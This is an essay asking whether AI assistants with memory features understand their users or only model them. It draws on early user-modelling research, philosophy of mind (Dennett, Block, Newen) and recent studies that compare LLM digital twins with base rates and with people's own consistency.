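# Can an AI System Understand a Person, or Only Model Them?

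## What a user model is and what it means to be understood

A user model is whatever a computer system stores or computes about a particular user and uses to shape its responses. A shop's website has a small one if it moves running shoes to the top of the page for someone who bought a pair last month. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have much larger ones. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on text to continue it and then train further to act as assistants. Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations, and the companies that sell them describe this as getting to know, or sometimes understanding, the user.

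Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to understand a person. On one view, anyone who can predict a person well enough understands them. On others, understanding also requires grasping the person's reasons, taking an interest in how things go for them, having a standpoint from which to disagree with them, being ready to revise one's judgement, or being in a relationship where each can make claims on the other. Even people may not always meet these stricter requirements. Whether an AI system understands its users depends on which view is right and on how the system behaves when tested.

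### Grundy and its successors

Designers of early interactive programs mostly worked with a picture of the typical user. Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals* that users often vary too much for that. She had already built an alternative called Grundy, a program that recommended novels, which she described in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979). Grundy was supposed to work roughly like a good librarian helping a stranger, by judging what the person was like from a few clues, suggesting a book, and adjusting.

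Rich didn't use a questionnaire because it would have been long and annoying, and because psychologists had found that people report badly on their own thinking and describe themselves differently depending on the company they are in. Instead, Grundy had users describe themselves in a few words and filled in the rest from stereotypes. A stereotype, in Rich's sense, is a bundle of characteristics, each with a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The one for a sports person gave the taste for thrills the maximum value of 5, with a rating of 700. A trigger, such as a first name or a word the user typed, activated a stereotype. Grundy then merged all the active stereotypes into a "user synopsis", which listed each attribute with its value, its rating and the grounds for it. Where stereotypes conflicted, the program took an average weighted by their ratings and lowered the confidence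 rating. One woman described herself to Grundy as a feminist and an intellectual. Her synopsis put her piety at −3 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a rating of only 423, because the stereotypes for "woman", "feminist" and "intellectual" conflicted.

Rich published a session between Grundy and a user named John Greene, who described himself with words including "Jewish" and "eccentric". The program inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion from "Jewish", so it suggested a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he declined, Grundy asked about its reasons for the suggestion one at a time until he confirmed that the relationship of man to God did not interest him, and it changed that entry in his profile. It also suggested Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, based on "eccentric", and he thought that sounded good. At the end of a session, the program saved the user's profile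 for the next visit. In a trial with 23 people, users approved 102 of the 141 suggestions that Grundy made from its models and 54 of 114 random ones, though approval meant only that the description appealed to them.

Ten years later the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, asked what user models contain, what they are for, and what evidence they rest on. On her account, facts about a person form a model only if they connect with one another, or with general knowledge, in a way that lets the system predict something and act on the prediction. The connection need not be causal. She noted that Grundy's categories involved no strong assumption about how one characteristic of a reader causes another.

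She found three purposes for a user model. It can help a system reach the right decision (effectiveness), reach it without wasted work (efficiency), or present it so that the person can follow and accept it (acceptability). In her example of a program for a benefits office, an applicant's disability helps determine the amount due, narrows the search for benefits the applicant could claim, and appears in the explanation the applicant receives. She does not list understanding the applicant as a purpose, and a program could serve all three purposes well without it.

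Sparck Jones was pessimistic about going much deeper, because the evidence for what goes on inside people is so weak. The applicant's reporting her pension down to the last three pence might show honesty or a passion for accuracy. In another example, a customer wants to travel to Istanbul by train, but not on a Sunday. A program could infer that he is religious and word its reply to suit a churchgoer, but he hasn't given his reason. She thought it safer to give him the train times and let him apply "his own model of himself". She also saw an advantage in this modest approach, because it was unlikely to fool people into thinking the system smarter than it is.

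### Where an LLM assistant keeps its picture of the user

A user model is most visible in the notes and summaries that a product stores as ordinary text outside the LLM and gives to the LLM in later chats. This product function is called a memory feature.

An assistant without any memory feature still adapts to its user, because an LLM generates each reply from the whole text of the conversation so far. The user's vocabulary, spelling and the assumptions in their questions all affect the reply. Sparck Jones imagined a program that did something similar in a benefits office. When the clerk types "grade 3 disabled", the jargon suggests experience, and when he adds that the applicant should get "a pretty lavish benefit", the adjective suggests hostility to the applicant. Her imaginary program recorded each conclusion as a separate entry, whereas an LLM can change its tone or level of detail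 without recording one.

Whatever the LLM infers in this way must exist somewhere in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers look there for information about a user's traits, such as age or education, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the trait from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the system uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the reply changes. They have found part of a user model, in the sense defined above, only if the reply changes.

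Users can read and correct notes, at least in part, but not activations. Even their view of the notes may be incomplete. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary ChatGPT shows users may leave out details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

### From a remark to a changed answer

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced the memory feature with an everyday example. A user mentions in a chat that she has a toddler who loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with the child's birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

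During the first chat, the LLM writes a short message to a tool named "bio". In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, Willison reports finding the instructions for this tool in the system prompt, the text that the product gives the LLM at the start of every conversation. The product saves the message as a line of text, something like "has a toddler who loves jellyfish". When the user opens a new chat, the product inserts the saved lines into the LLM's context, the text it works from. She asks for a card without mentioning jellyfish, but the context includes that detail, and the LLM bases its reply on both. None of this requires a change to the network itself.

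Saved notes depended on strong cues, such as being told explicitly to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats without being asked, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a much fuller version, according to the technology site Thurrott. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after the process, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a standard itinerary with plenty of hawker centres (open-air food halls). With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife photography, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning, and gives hawker centres lower priority because the user dislikes cramped seating when alone. After the trip, the process updates the memory from "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026".

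User models can now draw on more than chats. ChatGPT can use a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Google's equivalent, Personal Intelligence, works across the company's own products. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip without naming either the trip or the hotel, so Gemini has to gather the details from several places.

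A line such as "loves jellyfish" stays close to what the user said, but a summary that software writes from months of conversation can contain words she has never applied to herself.

### How companies describe memory

In February 2024, OpenAI first described memory modestly, as something that "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025, it had updated the same page to mention "what it already knows about you". In June 2025, it wrote there that free users would get short-term continuity, while paying subscribers would get "a longer term understanding of the user".

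Other companies had already used similar language. Microsoft's *Your AI Companion*, signed in April 2025 by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, promised that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". A month later, Microsoft's *Copilot doesn't just remember, it also understands you* (2025) said that Copilot helps people "feel understood and seen". Meta (2025) introduced its app as an assistant that "gets to know your preferences", and its announcement, as quoted in Axios' *New Meta app aims to make AI a social experience* (2025), also used the fuller phrase "built to get to know you". In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) wrote that the best assistants "know you and help you navigate" the world. OpenAI's 2026 post uses the phrase "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you".

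This is advertising, and "know" can be harmless shorthand for "has a record of". Microsoft explains in its April post that Copilot notes preferences and builds "a richer user profile". OpenAI is more specific about good memory, saying that ChatGPT should carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current over time. It tests, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Success on such tests would support the claim that an assistant remembers and uses what its users said. Microsoft's claim that Copilot knows who they are goes much further, and neither of Microsoft's posts offers evidence for it.

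Gaertner's essay on this change of language, *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026), describes a slip in the other direction. When Google demonstrated a tool for importing memories from rival assistants, the imported text was titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". Gaertner argues that being known is something a friend offers, and that a friend forgets, misremembers and checks in, whereas a log does none of this. The contrast is a little too neat, since ChatGPT's summary does change over time and plenty of friends never check in. But he is right to distinguish being known from being logged.

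### Mira's third refusal

In a hypothetical case, a firm offers an engineer named Mira the post of team lead for the third time, and for the third time she asks her AI assistant to draft a polite refusal. She has never told it why she refuses. Its memory feature has generated a note that she is risk-averse, based on her earlier refusals and some questions about fixed-rate mortgages. She actually refuses because the team lead has to rank the members of the team for dismissal, and they are her friends. The assistant writes a courteous letter that thanks the firm and says she values the stability of her present role.

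The assistant's information about Mira's profession, the offers she received and her refusals is clearly true. The note about risk may be true as well, but someone who is cautious with money can still turn down a post for a reason unrelated to caution.

It can also predict what she will do. Anyone who had seen the record would expect her to refuse a fourth offer, and would probably be right. Having facts about someone doesn't guarantee being able to predict her, and predicting her correctly doesn't require knowing why she acts as she does.

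Explaining Mira's refusal requires getting that account right, and the letter doesn't. Real products have the same problem. The technology site Android Authority reported Google's warning that Gemini may conclude that someone loves golf when they are only a supportive parent. The parent does spend hours at the golf course, and it is easy to predict that they will be there next Saturday, but Gemini would be wrong about why they go.

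Someone may be able to explain Mira's behavior correctly and still not understand her. Suppose a personnel analyst discovers that engineers who have worked with the same colleagues for years tend to decline promotion wherever team leads must rank people for dismissal. That explains a good part of what Mira does, but the analyst might still have no idea how the prospect of ranking her colleagues looks to her, or why it outweighs the money. Understanding, in the sense people usually want from one another, seems to include at least knowing these things. How much else it includes is disputed, and a defender of the predictive view will deny that it involves anything beyond more and better prediction. Conversely, a close friend who knows exactly why Mira refuses may be no good at guessing whether she would accept if the firm doubled the salary.

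### Being modelled and being read

A model of Mira represents her in a way that helps predict or influence what she does. Reading her means judging what her words and acts mean, and answering for that judgement if it is wrong.

If a colleague mistakes Mira's refusals for timidity and tells her so, he has interpreted her, but badly. She can object that he has got her wrong, and he should then at least explain why he thought so, and perhaps apologize. An actuary who puts her in a risk band to set an insurance premium has only modelled her. The band may be more accurate than the colleague's opinion, but if it doesn't fit her, the actuary has not necessarily misjudged anything she said or did.

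People model each other constantly, as Rich's librarian does in the first few seconds with a stranger, and the same person may go on to read the stranger too. So the distinction between modelling and reading doesn't separate machines from people. Reading someone doesn't guarantee understanding them either, as the colleague shows. Whether an AI system can read anyone remains open. If Mira finds the note and objects to it, her assistant will very likely apologise, and the product may well let her correct the entry, as ChatGPT's memory summary does. The definition doesn't settle whether the system has then answered for a judgement or only taken in another fact about her.

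## Whether predicting a person well is already understanding them

A defender of the predictive view would say there is no real difference between modelling Mira and understanding her. Her friends can't look into her mind either. They infer what she believes and wants from what she says and does, and use that to predict her behaviour. If an AI assistant does the same with a more accurate picture of her, the defender sees nothing further that "understanding" could mean.

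### The intentional stance

The best-known support for this view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of what it is to have beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that people predict one another by taking what he called the intentional stance. The predictor treats the other person as a rational agent and works out what that agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects the agent to do whatever would satisfy those wants if its beliefs were true.

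Dennett contrasted this with two other methods. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what a thing is made of. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Dennett's main rule for working out what someone ought to believe is to credit them with all the truths that matter to their interests and that their experience has put within reach. If a man watched someone load a gun, he knows it is loaded, and he will need an extraordinary story to convince anyone that he doesn't. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually consists of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because Jones told it to them, and they are right to think that Jones is clever and didn't mean to deceive them.

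Dennett claimed that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there yields no prediction that we didn't already have. Whether the method works on a given thing is an objective fact, though only someone who uses the method can discover it.

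This claim is about the person whose behaviour we predict, not about understanding, but it has a consequence for the predictor. If Mira's beliefs and desires are patterns that show up in this kind of prediction, then anyone or anything that predicts her this way across enough situations has found them, whatever it is made of. Her friend would not have seen anything further inside her that the predictor missed.

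The intentional stance requires more than accurate prediction. An actuary can use a table to estimate the odds that Mira will refuse a promotion without attributing any beliefs or desires to her. A predictor taking the intentional stance has to consider what refusing would achieve for her, so the method already includes an attempt to identify her reasons.

### Human beings have user models too

"It only has a model of her" would be a poor objection to the assistant if Mira's colleagues also relied on a model. Newen argues in *Understanding Others* (2015) that they do. Philosophers and psychologists had variously proposed that people understand others by applying a theory of how minds work, by imagining themselves in the other's place, by seeing emotions directly in faces and posture, or by interacting. Newen thinks people do all of these, depending on the situation. He adds that the debate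 had neglected how people organise what they already know about one another. He argues that they keep person models, each a collection of features that someone remembers as belonging to one person or one type of person.

In one example, Michael sees his son pick up a glass in the kitchen. A general theory of human behaviour would suggest that the boy wants a drink. But Michael knows that his son always drinks from the bottle at home, and picks up a glass only to practise magic tricks.

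Newen calls implicit models of a person "person schemata" and explicit ones "person images". A schema is hard to put into words. It includes the person's face, voice and way of moving, and a practical sense of how to deal with them. An image contains things like names, character traits and life stories. A schema and an image of the same person can conflict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but protects him when he gets the chance to do so. Newen explains this as a conflict between Huck's image of Jim as a slave and a schema that came from their growing friendship. In Capgras syndrome, a man may agree that the woman in front of him looks, speaks and behaves exactly like his wife, yet insist that she is an impostor. According to Newen, the man's image of his wife is intact, but his schema lacks the usual feeling of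 familiarity.

The notes that a memory feature saves are something like person images, and whatever an LLM's activations encode about a user is something like a schema. But a schema in Newen's sense comes from seeing and dealing with a person, and it includes an emotional response to them. People's models of each other also share some of the faults of Grundy's, since they are full of stereotypes. Newen cites evidence that police officers and judges, as well as laypeople, have held rape victims responsible for the assault because of their revealing clothes.

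So having a model of someone is compatible with understanding them, but Newen's theory doesn't show that a model is enough. He treats the model as background knowledge, separate from the impression or judgement that a person forms with its help when they meet someone.

### The case for LLMs

Some months before ChatGPT appeared, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that LLMs can understand people. He worked at Google, and in one conversation with its chatbot LaMDA he described how Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and goes out, and how Bob then hides them under a sofa cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first on her return, LaMDA named the drawer. He argued that conversation requires this skill, because to stay consistent a speaker has to keep track of what the listener would notice, including the listener's picture of the speaker. He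 concluded that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", and that LaMDA "forms models of us". He thinks we should stop calling this fake understanding until someone can say how to tell it from the real kind.

It's a fair challenge, but a few conversations are weak evidence, and he acknowledges in a note that they are anecdotal. Psychologists have used stories like Alice's for decades, so an LLM might get them right because its training text contains so many. Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman tested LLMs on altered versions in 2023. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. GPT-3.5 could handle that. Ullman then made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the person would now see the popcorn. But Pi and colleagues later found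 that many of these errors disappeared when the story explained what a transparent bag lets people see. GPT-3.5 had apparently had more trouble understanding transparent bags than reasoning about beliefs. It is long out of date, and its scores are little guide to how current assistants perform, but the dispute shows how hard it is to tell from an answer, right or wrong, how the model reached it.

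In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They take it as an ordinary observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue, using assumptions about how mental states are connected, that it must have much of the rest of a mind too. A doubter will say that describing the exchange this way already assumes the conclusion, and Cappelen and Dever spend a good part of the book on this objection.

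Cappelen and Dever argue most convincingly against the claim that an LLM is "just autocomplete". An LLM may well be autocomplete, but it doesn't follow that it is only that, any more than it follows from Michael Jordan's being a basketball player that he is only a basketball player. The critic might add that text prediction explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that LLMs understand them, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that they don't. They also warn against treating bizarre mistakes as proof that an LLM has no mind, since small children make many of them too.

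Cappelen and Dever state that they are not functionalists and that their argument, though it sounds like functionalism, doesn't presuppose it. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with states in the right roles has a mind. A functionalist could argue more directly that if understanding Mira means having states that take in evidence about her, connect it, and guide how one responds to her, then an LLM with such states understands her. Cappelen and Dever's argument doesn't reach that conclusion, because understanding a question isn't the same as understanding the person who asks it. A receptionist can understand a stranger's question about where the lift is without understanding the stranger.

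Some recent papers try to avoid an all-or-nothing verdict. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to perform tasks reliably, from human-like understanding. Lin also distinguishes competence from agency, and warns against taking fluent text as evidence of beliefs or desires. On this account, LLMs have considerable competence but not embodied, human-like minds. Keller and Eisenmann likewise argue that a simple training objective doesn't rule out cognition, though they accept that it may differ from ours. These arguments don't settle whether functional understanding is really a kind of understanding, but defining it by tasks lets researchers specify a task and measure how well a system performs it.

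### Same request, different words

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, do this for one narrow task, working out what a user wants from a request. One traveller asks whether there is a faster way to Terminal B, and another complains that Terminal B is so far away and asks about shortcuts. They want the same thing. On Kunievsky and Evans' definition, an LLM understands its users' intent if it meets two conditions for every pair of prompts:

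- **Consistency:** if the prompts express the same intent, the LLM's possible responses have the same probabilities for both.
- **Sensitivity:** if the prompts express different intents, those probabilities differ.

In symbols, τ(p) is the intent behind a prompt p, and π(·|p) is the distribution of responses to it. Consistency requires that π(·|p₁) = π(·|p₂) whenever τ(p₁) = τ(p₂), and sensitivity requires that the distributions differ whenever the intents differ.

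Hardly any LLM could meet this standard exactly, because slightly rewording a prompt may make "three" a little more likely than "3". Kunievsky and Evans therefore let an evaluator decide which prompts share an intent and which responses count as equivalent, and allow for small differences. They then ask how much of the variation in an LLM's responses comes from differences in intent, how much from differences in wording, and how much remains when the prompt stays the same.

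Suppose an LLM gets two wordings of "How long is the walk to Terminal B?" and its answers average 10 minutes for one and 14 for the other. Its answers to two wordings of "How long should I allow for security?" average 28 and 32 minutes. The averages for the two intents are 12 and 30, so the variance between intents is 81. The average for each wording is 2 minutes from the average for its intent, which adds a variance of 4. If variation among repeated answers to an identical prompt adds another 15, the total variance is 100, of which intent accounts for 81 per cent and wording for 4 per cent. If an LLM understood its users' intent well, intent would account for a large share of the variance and wording for a small one.

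Kunievsky and Evans produced different wordings of the same request by translating prompts through a series of very different languages and back into English. They tested five LLMs from the LLaMA and Gemma families on requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. Intent usually accounted for a greater share of the variation in responses from the larger LLMs, but the gains were uneven across subjects and often modest. The larger LLMs were also more sensitive to wording.

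The definition deliberately does not require the answer to be right. An LLM with only 2020 data could give the same outdated answer to every version of a question about the economy in 2023 and still count as understanding it. The definition also treats "intent" narrowly, as the response the user wants. Kunievsky and Evans say that a question about a coin toss and one about whether a random number is positive have the same intent if both call for a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. The people asking these questions might still be thinking about quite different things.

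A more serious limitation for understanding a person is that the test treats wording as noise, when wording is often the best evidence of what someone is like, as with the clerk's "lavish" in Sparck Jones's benefits office. Mira's assistant could pass this test easily but would still be wrong about why she refuses. It would write her a polite refusal however she phrased her request, and an acceptance if she asked for one instead.

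### An hour with Aunt Bertha

A system could also pass tests like this by a method that hardly anyone would call understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, another paper from 1981. From all the conversations that someone could type in an hour, a vast but finite number, a team of programmers picks out those in which one party always replies sensibly and stores them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

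When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth. It can continue for the whole hour, whatever the person types. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

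Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, but his example also applies to prediction. He allows that the programmers might use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The tape would then hold a perfect forecast of an hour's conversation with her. Somebody had to understand her to make that forecast, but the machine only looks up replies on the tape.

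Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information quite differently, so he doesn't require a mind to work like a human one. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent, and he admits that he can't say much about what the others have that this one lacks. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that his argument is unsound, and that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough test of behaviour could still settle the question.

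LLMs don't work like Block's machine because, as Lin points out, training doesn't produce a table of canned completions. Nobody could build such a table. If the person typing had just ten possible remarks at each of 60 turns, the machine would need 10⁶⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real system has limited storage and has to deal with new remarks, so it has to rely on regularities. Block's machine is a counterexample to the idea that successful prediction by any means amounts to understanding, but it isn't evidence that LLMs lack understanding.

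### The Martians

Dennett, who defends this view, discusses a second counterexample, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had raised as an objection to him. Suppose Martians arrive who know enough physics to predict human beings particle by particle. They can work out days in advance what ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking about brokers or what brokers want. Nozick suggested that if such beings can predict us without attributing beliefs to us, then perhaps beliefs exist only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

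Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order with different movements, or somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see that all of these would have been the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

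He then sets a Martian against a human in a predicting contest. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen, asks her husband whether he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out every turn of the journey and how the driver slows down just in time to avoid a collision. The human's success without these calculations looks like magic to him.

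Dennett concedes that the Martians have missed something about us, even though their predictions are perfect. So even complete accuracy isn't enough on his own view, and the predictor also has to see people in terms of what they believe and want. Kunievsky and Evans' consistency condition tests a small part of this by checking whether a system recognises the same request in many different wordings. An LLM's training doesn't settle whether it sees people this way. People often write about beliefs and wishes, so tracking them would help a system predict text, but the system could predict the next word of Mira's letter correctly without recognising what she is doing by sending it.

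### The defender's reply

Dennett thinks his view survives this objection. The Martian who enters the contest already treats his opponent as someone who believes a prediction and wants to win. Beings who make theories and talk to one another must see themselves this way, so the Martians have the concepts they need but have failed to apply them to us. On Dennett's account, they are missing another kind of prediction, which is much coarser than physics and holds however the details turn out.

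Dennett's paper also contains an answer to Block. Saying that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold is a sort of joke, since someone could connect the same device to a water tank and its states would then be about water. If we give it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it becomes much harder to use for anything except heating that room, because its states now have so many connections with one another and with the world. So a system that lets us make many predictions from the intentional stance needs a rather special internal structure, and a defender can say that a lookup table doesn't have it. Block would answer that one could in principle make a table for a robot too, covering every possible sequence of sights and sounds. Block's argument is stronger as a point about definitions, but Dennett's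 reply works for anything that somebody could actually build.

This view also handles Mira's case better than one might expect. The note that calls her risk-averse explains her refusals by something she wants, and it predicts them correctly. But suppose the firm offers her the same post without the duty to rank her colleagues for dismissal. Going by the note, she will refuse again, while a friend who knows her reason would expect her to consider it. The wrong explanation leads to a wrong prediction about an offer she has not yet received. So some of what looked like a deeper grasp of Mira is prediction over a wider range of cases. Dennett accepts that two accounts of a person might predict equally well over the whole range, and says there may then be no fact about which is correct, though he thinks this hardly ever matters in practice with human beings.

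If prediction of this kind is enough for understanding, then we can find out whether an AI system understands Mira by testing how well it predicts her in particular, over how wide a range of cases, and whether it does so by way of what she believes and wants. Anyone who thinks that understanding takes more needs a harder example, in which two people make the same predictions about Mira for the same reasons and only one of them understands her. The two might be a swindler who has studied her for months and her oldest friend. A defender of the prediction view will say that the swindler does understand her and simply doesn't wish her well. Someone who disagrees has to name what the friend has in addition, and explain why it is part of understanding Mira rather than just part of being her friend.

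## Testing whether a system models the individual or only the type

Even if understanding is only prediction, the prediction has to be about Mira herself. Her assistant might predict that she will refuse the next offer only because most engineers like her refuse such offers. If 70 per cent of people with her profile refuse, a system that always predicts refusal will be right about 70 per cent of them without any information specific to Mira. A system's accuracy therefore means little until we compare it with the base rate, the share of a group that behaves in a given way (here 70 per cent).

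### A hundred engineers

Suppose the firm makes its offer to 100 engineers with Mira's profile, and 70 refuse while 30 accept. System A always predicts refusal and gets 70 right. System B has read each engineer's messages. It correctly predicts 60 of the 70 refusals and 20 of the 30 acceptances, so it gets 80 right. The ten additional correct predictions come from information about the individuals.

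Whether ten is a lot depends on how many more were possible. People aren't perfectly consistent, and if 90 of the engineers would give the same answer when asked again two weeks later, then 90 is a more reasonable target than 100. System B has covered half the distance from the base rate to that target:

(accuracy − base rate) / (self-consistency − base rate) = (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5

Another useful check is to shuffle the predictions so that each engineer gets one made for somebody else. System A still scores 70. System B drops to about 58, because it predicts refusal for 70 of the 100 engineers and those predictions now match the right people only by chance.

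A system can also capture some differences between individuals and still be less accurate than the base rate. System C correctly predicts the answers of 50 engineers who refuse and 18 who accept, for a total of 68, two fewer than System A. But it predicts refusal for 71 per cent of those who refuse and only 40 per cent of those who accept, so it can tell the two groups apart to some extent. Researchers detect this with a correlation across people, which measures how far people with higher predictions also give higher answers.

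### Dividing by the person's own consistency

Studies that predict how particular individuals will answer questions often report normalised accuracy, which is the system's accuracy divided by the person's consistency. If a system matches 68 per cent of someone's answers, and that person gives the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

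The adjustment is reasonable, but it doesn't correct for the base rate. If the most common answer to each question matches the person's answer 60 per cent of the time, a system that always gives the most common answer has a normalised accuracy of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The system with 0.85 is only 40 per cent of the way from that baseline to 1.00, the score for matching the person's own consistency.

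A score can exceed 1.0. Someone who answers yes at random nine times in ten will repeat their previous answer 82 per cent of the time, but a system that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time.

### Two hours of interview

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave an LLM the full transcript of each interview and told it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, the simulations matched 68.85 per cent of people's answers. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the widely quoted figure of 0.85. Simulations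 that had only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer LLM from Anthropic, and included the base rate. The most common answer to each question matched 59.3 per cent of people's answers. The model matched 60.4 per cent when given demographic information, 69.4 per cent when given the interview, and 72.8 per cent when given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. The participants' own consistency was 79.5 per cent. By the formula used for the engineers, demographics closed about 5 per cent of the gap between the base rate and the participants' consistency, the interview closed half, and the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds.

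The revision also tested whether the simulations resembled the person or a generic respondent, simulated by an LLM with no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic respondent 75 per cent of the time and with the person only 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, agreement with the generic respondent fell to 64 per cent and agreement with the person rose to 73 per cent. This is good evidence that the LLM was using information about individuals.

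Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, so the system only had to find it. For about four in ten, the interviews gave a basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. That inference applies a generalisation about students to a fact about one person, and people understand one another in much the same way. Using a stereotype is therefore compatible with knowing something about the individual.

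But the interviews didn't clearly help predict how participants would play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice in each game gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, with no significant difference between those that had the interview and those that had only demographics. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21 on average, so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

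### Twins that resemble one another

A digital twin, in this research, is an LLM that uses data about a particular person to answer questions on their behalf. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes twins of 2,058 Americans, who had each spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics. The twins received most of these answers and had to predict the rest. Their predictions scored 71.72 per cent for accuracy, while the participants scored 81.72 per cent when they answered the same questions a second time. The twins were therefore about 88 per cent as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers.

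Random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, so that result is less impressive than it sounds next to 0.85. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, which is sensible for a numerical scale but makes high scores easy to get. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

Several of the same researchers then tested the twins on new material in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They ran 19 studies with 1,784 of the original participants, on subjects from creativity to hiring algorithms. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. The same LLM scored 0.746 with only demographic information and 0.734 with no information about the person. Giving the LLM hundreds of a person's answers therefore raised its accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it nothing.

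The twins did a little better at telling people apart. Their average correlation with people's answers was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence. They explain how correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. An LLM that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. With more information it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the two are now in the right order.

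The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of an LLM given only the person's demographics than to those of the person it was supposed to represent.

### Jazz and cilantro

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins and similar simulations with a baseline that predicts each person will give the average of everyone else's answers to the question. This baseline outscored the LLM in all four datasets, including those from *Twin-2K-500* and the 19 later studies.

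The comparison slightly disadvantages the LLM, because the rival uses other people's actual answers to the same question, whereas the LLM has to estimate what people in general would say. Its predictions could capture something about Mira and still lose because it misjudges everyone else, much like System C. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average human answer to each question, m, from both the person's answer, z, and the LLM's prediction, and measured the correlation between the two differences. The LLM's predictions accounted for 5.28 per cent of the variance in d = z − m in the *Twin-2K-500* data, and for between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent across the four datasets.

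This small amount was specific to the individual. In the data from the 19 later studies, the figure was 4.44 per cent when each prediction was matched to the right person, but it never exceeded 0.036 per cent when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among participants.

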